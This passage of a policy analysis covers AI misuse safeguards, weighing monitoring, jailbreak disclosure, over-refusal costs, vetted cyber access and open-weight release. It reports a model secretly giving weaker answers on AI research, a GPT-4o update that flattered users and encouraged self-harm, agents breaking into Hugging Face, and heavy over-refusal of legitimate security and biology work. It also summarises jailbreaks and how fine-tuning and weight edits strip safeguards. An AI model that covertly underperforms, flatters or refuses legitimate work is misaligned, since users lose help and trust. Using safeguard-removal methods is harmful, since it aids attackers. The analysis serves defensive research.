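Many businesses objected. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because of rules on confidential data, and that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says this can protect privacy as effectively as storing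 no data, while still letting Anthropic police malicious use. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set 30 days as the default minimum retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers could use these models without retention for their own internal business applications until they moved to the new system. The classifiers still checked their traffic in real time.

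Even a temporary exemption removes records from the kind of account that attackers have stolen before. Anthropic said such thefts were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The new system might solve this problem, but it lets customers decide who reviews flagged activity, so its success will depend partly on how quickly they respond.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Outside researchers can help a developer block a jailbreak sooner by reporting it before criminals make much use of it. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary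 countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the jailbreak's severity. The promise sets no deadline for confirmation or a full repair.

Classifiers allow quick repairs because a provider can change them without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. A provider can also loosen them. Anthropic later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

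But this only helps if people can report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue in AI Frontiers that the reporting system is broken. They found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

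In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for safety problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, but a company that ignores such a report cannot fix the weakness quickly, however good its classifiers are.

The rules are strictest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear findings. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for these, but a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

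Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic opened this channel after the US government had acted over a cyber jailbreak. Their explanation is plausible, but details of a biological jailbreak may also be more dangerous to publish than details of a cyber one.

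Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company has fixed it, anyone can use it to get dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential. Google doesn't run a disclosure programme because it holds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the reporting tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Anthropic's June repair partly supports this, though it dealt with one narrow technique.

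Companies also have less respectable reasons for keeping successful jailbreaks secret. A public record of them is embarrassing and might help someone who sues the company for negligence. Too much secrecy can also be dangerous, since researchers who dislike the confidentiality terms may post their findings on social media or sell them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Software companies can usually publish the details of a flaw fairly safely once they have fixed it, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can repair.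 That could justify keeping a biological jailbreak secret for years, but it doesn't justify hiding how long the repair took, because an attacker learns very little from that.

### When the later layers matter

A service can be adequately protected even if monitoring doesn't work, as long as the earlier checks are strong enough. In the worked example, 2% of attackers get past the strong safeguards, and the provider stops half of them in time. If the provider stopped none of them, the expected harm at an uplift of 0.0001 would rise from $10 million to $20 million, and the model would still be worth $430 million a year.

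Whether the weakly guarded model is a net liability depends on the later layers of defense. Since 90% of attackers get past its safeguards, the provider would have to stop about 44% of those who do in time for the benefits to equal the harm, assuming the same uplift. The provider can't show that it does this by listing its safeguards, but it could find out by having testers carry out realistic attacks through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and counting how many are stopped before they get all the help they need.

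Fable 5 seems closer to the strongly guarded model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it among 1,500 attacks. But these findings mostly concern refusal training and classifiers. Anthropic's 30-day retention and round-the-clock team are reasons to expect good monitoring, but they don't show how many attackers it catches or how soon. Until someone outside the company has checked measurements of both, a cautious assessor should set d to zero.

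That assumption makes little difference when uplift is low, but at an uplift of 0.004 it turns the strongly guarded model's gain of $50 million a year into a loss of $350 million. For a model that dangerous, "defence in depth" cannot be relied on until somebody has measured how well the later layers work.

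## What wide access is worth, and what over-refusal costs

The worked example used an assumed benefit of $500 million a year. For a real model, the benefit is at least as hard to estimate as the harm, because it is spread in small amounts across millions of users. Developers mostly publish test scores and success stories, which show what a model can do but not what people gain from it.

### What users gain

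Like uplift, the benefit of a release is the improvement over the best alternative. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.2, scientists could switch to Astra and lose fairly little. People who use it for freelance work would lose more, since Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, and Astra scored 20.8%. Anthropic reported these scores itself, and neither test measures money or time saved.

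The evidence for particular uses is uneven. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model found the cause of a rare crash at the investment firm Millennium, which the firm's engineers had failed to explain for several years. This is a single success that Anthropic, which sells the model, chose to publicise. In education, Anthropic expects students to get more help with biology now that it has loosened its safeguards, but it gives no measure of how much they learn.

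The evidence of benefit is stronger in science. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. But Mythos 5.1 is the restricted model, so the result supports giving it to qualified scientists rather than to everyone. The public model, Fable 5.1, made a new elevation map of a third of Venus from old radar images. The map shows details as small as two to three kilometres across, compared with 10 to 20 kilometres in earlier data.

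Most of the published figures concern defensive security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In a May update, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system.

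These discoveries also came from restricted models. Better evidence for general release is a report by the security news site CyberScoop that Claude Security, a product then using the public model Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Counting repairs is also more informative than counting discoveries, because attackers can still exploit an unrepaired flaw.

Even a small improvement in security could be worth a great deal. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost about $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. Preventing 0.1% of that would be worth $500 million, which equals the whole benefit in the worked example.

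Safeguards can preserve most of this value. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and 60.9% with the looser Mythos safeguards. On the scientific computing test, the two versions of 5.2 differed by only 0.7 percentage points. When the safeguards intervened, a weaker model usually finished the task. The safeguards mostly hinder people who work in the subjects they cover.

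### Why defenders may gain more from finding flaws

Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. A defender who learns of a flaw can repair it and protect everyone who installs the repair, while an attacker still has to write a working exploit and reach a target that has the flaw. Anthropic adds that the US government has long considered responsible disclosure to be in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

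The argument depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. Suppose attackers using a public model need 60 days to find a software flaw and turn it into an attack. If the software's developer finds the flaw on the first day and every user installs a fix within 30 days, the attackers get nothing. If it takes 180 days for every user to install the fix, the attackers have 120 days to use the attack.

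Repairs were already too slow in May 2026, when Anthropic said that progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the vulnerabilities the models had found. Claude Security's users were patching about 100 a day. At that rate, 10,000 would take 100 days, and those in critical software are probably slower to fix than most. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warn that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers using AI will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

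Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. This is especially dangerous for hospital equipment and factory machinery, whose owners may take years to install an update.

Defenders also lose their advantage if an attacker jailbreaks the only model that can find a certain kind of flaw. Anthropic blocked the most difficult searches on Fable 5 for this reason. In September 2026, it relaxed the rule and let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still diverts requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on an organisation's systems) and scan compiled programs. The restriction on scanning compiled programs makes some sense because a company can usually scan the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled version.

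### The safety margin

A classifier has to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones by how dangerous they look. Some legitimate requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones, so lowering the threshold for blocking stops more attackers but also more legitimate users. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but takes time to develop.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but accepted it in order to release the model's other abilities widely. The classifier it added after the June jailbreak flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

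Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, explaining that harmful and useful work can be very hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model on 9 June and announced the improved biology classifier on 7 August. Accepting over-refusal in biology therefore gave programmers, writers and other users the model about two months earlier. This was probably better for society than waiting, though not for biologists.

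### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests. The classifier catches 99% of them, or 99, and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000. The chance that a blocked request is harmful is

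b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), s is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Here the chance is about 0.2%, so the service blocks roughly 505 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

This can still be worthwhile. If each mistaken block costs a user $5 in lost time, the total cost is $250,000. The classifier is then worth using if each harmful request it stops would have caused more than about $2,500 of expected harm. In the earlier worked example, each attacker who got uninterrupted help from the model caused $1 million of expected harm at the higher uplift and $100,000 at the lower. Both are far above $2,500.

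But blocking a request does not always stop the attacker, who may reword it or use another model. If only one block in 100 ends an attempt, the break-even point rises to about $250,000. The classifier is then worth having only at the higher uplift. If the blocked information is freely available elsewhere, the classifier prevents no harm and the $250,000 is wasted.

Suppose a service widens its safety margin by lowering its blocking threshold, which raises the share of harmful requests caught from 99% to 99.9% and the share of legitimate requests blocked from 0.5% to 2%. The service stops 0.9 more harmful requests on average and blocks another 150,000 legitimate ones. At $5 per blocked legitimate request, each extra harmful request stopped costs about $830,000. Even if every block ended an attempt, the wider margin would be worth this cost only at the higher uplift. A wide margin is therefore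 much easier to defend for biological weapons than for routine computer security.

Because a blocked request is unlikely to be harmful, a provider should also respond to it mildly. Anthropic sends such requests to a weaker model, which inconveniences legitimate users only slightly. Closing accounts after a single block would shut out about 500 legitimate users for every attacker.

Some users can also face a much higher rate of mistaken blocks than the average. Suppose security specialists send 100,000 requests, 1% of the total, but receive half of the mistaken blocks. They would lose 25,000 requests, or one in four, while everyone else would lose about one in 400. Many specialists would find the model unusable, even though most users would hardly notice the classifier.

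### Measurements and complaints

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 and the interventions were independent, a 5% rate would mean that the safeguards intervened in about one request in 390. The 5% figure also includes harmful requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is an upper limit on over-refusal.

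Specialists had a much worse experience. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to the security news site SC Media. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding among the benign uses it does not intend to block. These are anecdotes from the first days after release, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models generally.

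Anthropic has since said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. Part of this reduction comes from allowing searches for vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure improvement in the classifier's accuracy. The 85% cut in diverted biology requests mainly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday medical questions. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous biology but doesn't publish how much it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from greater precision and how much from accepting more risk.

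Professional biologists gained little from the change. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to Opus models for now.

The loss may have shrunk as the Opus models improved. On a later protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. A biologist using the ordinary version of Opus 5.5 might do worse, because that version has safeguards.

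### How vetted access works

Vetted access is a compromise between blocking specialists and giving everyone the unguarded model. In the base-rate example, if specialists moved four-fifths of their requests to a vetted programme, mistaken blocks would fall from 50,000 to 30,000, and the provider would not have to loosen the public classifier.

Project Glasswing began as a small, invitation-only programme. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, which had to meet the company's security requirements. They came from more than 15 countries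 and sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a broader system with three access levels, which the company introduced on 6 October 2026. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red.

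| Level of access | Main uses | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 users; review involves the US government |
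| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and adults | Newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Businesses | The most specialised model needs separate approval |

An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense level must show government photo identification and describe their security work. A firm applying for Red Team access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A small firm without this can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions.

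Vetting can be quick for people who qualify. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, reports that Claude blocked a researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme.

Approval makes an account more valuable to a thief. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

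### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join only the lower levels, which may give them little help with advanced work. OpenAI tested its models on requests such as bypassing a login system or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. It is reasonable to refuse such dangerous requests from most members of the public, but the refusals also affect skilled researchers who work alone.

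OpenAI has narrowed this route. In August, it described both levels as open to approved individuals. It now accepts individual applications only for Blue, though a few people have Red access as an exception. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

Access can also depend on nationality, and defenders still face attacks while they wait for approval. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, while the company worked with the US government to expand access. In June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating for access to Mythos Preview.

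Both programmes also keep most members from building the model into products that customers can query directly. The precaution is sensible because an attacker could otherwise become a customer, but it keeps the tools from small businesses that buy security from outside providers.

### The concentration of power

Critics object that restriction gives a few companies too much power over who can defend themselves and do research. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms with access can sell services their rivals cannot match, and the AI companies earn money from a model they call too dangerous for the public. A developer could exaggerate a danger, or be slow to improve its public safeguards, because scarcity is profitable.

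The objection was even sharper when Anthropic restricted its model's help with AI research. According to the documentation for Fable 5, the model would secretly give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for such research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress and is harmful overall.

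Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. Its critics were right about the secrecy, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may waste weeks on it. After an open refusal, they could use another model. Open restrictions on cyberattacks or virology are easier to defend, because they protect the public as well as the company's lead.

Defenders of vetted access reply that developers can share the benefits without sharing the model. Claude Security now uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code and suggest patches, without giving them the unrestricted model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source developers secure their software. This approach works well for a company that wants its own code checked but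 poorly for scientists and security researchers, who need to ask questions that nobody has built a product to answer.

Restriction may also be the only realistic way to release some abilities. In the worked example, vetted access became the best choice once uplift was high enough, even though it produced less than a third of the benefit of public release. That justifies restricting access, but not letting the developer alone choose who gets it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to host large security projects such as Glasswing. Letting that body decide who gets access would address the critics' concerns better than offering more free credits.

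## Open-weight models: benefits, removable safeguards and no recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model or apply any safeguard that depends on monitoring traffic. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised machines and others run on a personal device.

### What the developer gives up

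A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when people run open-weight models themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its models. If those people had run a model on their own computers, Anthropic could not have examined their requests or closed their accounts.

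Refusal training stays in the downloaded weights, but further training can remove it. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) retrained a small open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain at the time. Before retraining, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards they rarely refused, and all scored above 80%.

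Three of these four models were hosted, so a provider that lets customers retrain its hosted model faces part of the same problem. But Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attack on those three. DeepSeek could not impose such a filter on people who had already downloaded R1.

Newer open models have the same weakness. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic also cut the refusal rate to 6%, or 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, by altering the weights. The altered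 model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in these results, but OpenAI has removed the refusals from one of its own open models just as thoroughly.

Only one person has to do this work, because others can download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. The difficulty of jailbreaking an open-weight model is therefore a poor measure of its risk. The risk depends on how much the model could help an attacker once its safeguards are removed. Murphy and colleagues recommend assessing every model that users can retrain as if it had no safeguards.

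Refusals in an open model are still useful to honest users. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan said that a company hosting an open model itself wants it to behave reasonably by default, according to iAfrica. Refusals may also deter someone acting on impulse, but they are a poor defence against anyone prepared to look for a modified copy.

### The case for open weights

Researchers and businesses favour open models because they can run them locally, adapt them and usually pay less, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper than Claude in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, though it didn't get as far.

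Running a model locally also protects privacy, because confidential data never has to leave the organisation. This helps the businesses that could not accept Anthropic's 30-day records.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available.

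Another argument for open models is independence. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that they end a dependence on single suppliers that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". The worry is realistic, since customers around the world lost Fable 5 when it was suspended in June 2026 after a decision by the US government. A company running a downloaded model would have kept working. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

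Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Vetted access could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face already had it or could get it within hours.

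In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and the Hindustan Times put the number of signatories at nearly 150 companies. Huang accepts that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than open models harm security.

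Some of the signatories would profit from openness. The Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia has more customers when many small companies build AI, and that Meta's free Llama models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's interest in selling a closed model doesn't make its warnings wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, but his *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about models with dangerous capabilities. Amodei doubts that wide access to such models helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending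 against it would take years at best.

The letter also says openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities, as happens with open-source software. The comparison works for flaws that harm the user. A company installs a security patch because the flaw puts it at risk, but a criminal whose model helps with crimes has no reason to switch to a new version that refuses.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data

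Since retraining can recover knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, some researchers try to stop the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons.

The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then screen the rest for removal. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training.

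O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models rated each answer separately instead of comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by earlier methods, which failed within several hundred steps.

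Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, that is about $136, so computing power is no obstacle. Finding suitable text could be harder. The whole project that produced the biology questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, which would stop many individuals but not a government.

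A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An attacker who already has the right scientific paper may not need much more help, but a model that could find, combine and explain several papers might still help substantially.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. When OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. But halving the text is much weaker than removing it, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. After reviewing these and other results, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also say it is unclear whether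 larger models need more extensive filtering, so success with a small model may not carry over to one like GLM-5.3.

Filtering training data is less promising for cybersecurity, because a model that has never learned how attackers exploit software would also be less useful to people defending that software.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model's safeguards survive retraining. One technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it protected against ordinary questions about as well as filtering did. It also made the models worse at using dangerous information supplied by the user, which filtering could not do. Combining the two protected the models better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied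 the information.

Circuit breaking was also fragile. Retraining the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid it, so a business could remove the protection by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

Other techniques have a similar record. Their inventors often report that a model withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best last only several hundred retraining steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Techniques that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars. A developer who publishes a model that contains dangerous knowledge therefore cannot rely on tamper resistance to stop attackers from getting it.

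### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions. The first was whether attackers could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

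In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its scores on general tests. They then trained one version to do biology with a web browser and another to solve 264 hacking challenges.

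On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3, an older hosted model, below High. On four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The hacking practice made little difference. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

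OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small and released gpt-oss.

This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it measures u assuming that p is 1. It probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk from existing models, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models to make them as dangerous as possible. But they used fairly simple tools and limited training data, so a real attacker might do better. Attackers can also apply techniques invented years later to the copies they already have.

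OpenAI assessed its own model, but it published the results. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

### When open release is worthwhile

An open release puts p at 1 and d close to 0, and its safeguards cost almost nothing. The formula for net value then becomes

net value = B − N × u × L

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse the model and a successful attack costs $10 billion. Suppose also that an open release is worth $800 million a year, compared with $500 million for a hosted one, because it offers privacy, independence and lower prices. The table compares the two in millions of dollars.

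| Uplift (u) | Open release | Hosted, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +700 | +449 |
| 0.00005 | +300 | +445 |
| 0.0001 | −200 | +440 |

At low uplift, open release is clearly better, and keeping the model closed would cost society about $250 million a year. Above an uplift of about 0.000035, the hosted model is better, although open release still does more good than harm up to 0.00008. Beyond that, open release is a net liability.

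A developer can therefore defend an open release by showing that the unguarded model adds little uplift, whether because the model is weak, equally good open models already exist, or filtering has removed the dangerous knowledge. If filtering cut uplift from 0.0001 to 0.00001, it would turn a loss of $200 million into a gain of $700 million.

Pointing to refusals is not a good defence, because they leave u unchanged for anyone who removes them. They might lower N by discouraging some people, but those people are probably the least likely to carry out a serious attack, so expected harm would fall by much less than N.

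### The lack of a recall

A provider can withdraw a hosted model that turns out worse than expected. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them.

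The ability to withdraw a model is most valuable when nobody is sure how dangerous it is. If the developer expects an uplift of 0.00001 but the true figure is 0.001, the open model would cause $10 billion of expected harm in a year. A hosted model whose safeguards had failed completely would do harm at the same rate, but if the provider noticed and withdrew it after a month, the total would be about $830 million. An open release therefore needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

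Developers can gather some of that evidence by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving a small group access first, or hosting the model for a time, and publishing the weights only after watching how people use it. This delays the benefits of openness but may reveal dangers that laboratory tests missed.

Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models aren't fully under their developers' control either. Thieves can steal the weights, and competitors can imitate a model by training a cheaper one on its answers, which is called distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models.

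The reply is correct, but it only partly narrows the difference between hosting and open release. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the hosted model's weights leak and spread freely. At an uplift of 0.0001, the hosted model's expected harm rises from $10 million to $109 million. It is still worth $341 million a year, while open release loses $200 million. At an uplift of 0.004, the risk of a leak makes the hosted model lose $3.9 billion a year, but open release would lose about $39 billion. In that case, the risk of theft is a reason to improve security or not to build the model, since a thief can also take weights that a company has never deployed.

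Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for having the weights. It takes time, the provider may notice it, and the copy learns only from the answers it receives. If classifiers block the most dangerous answers, the copy should learn less about those subjects, although it might learn about them from other sources.

### From monitoring to the open models of 2026

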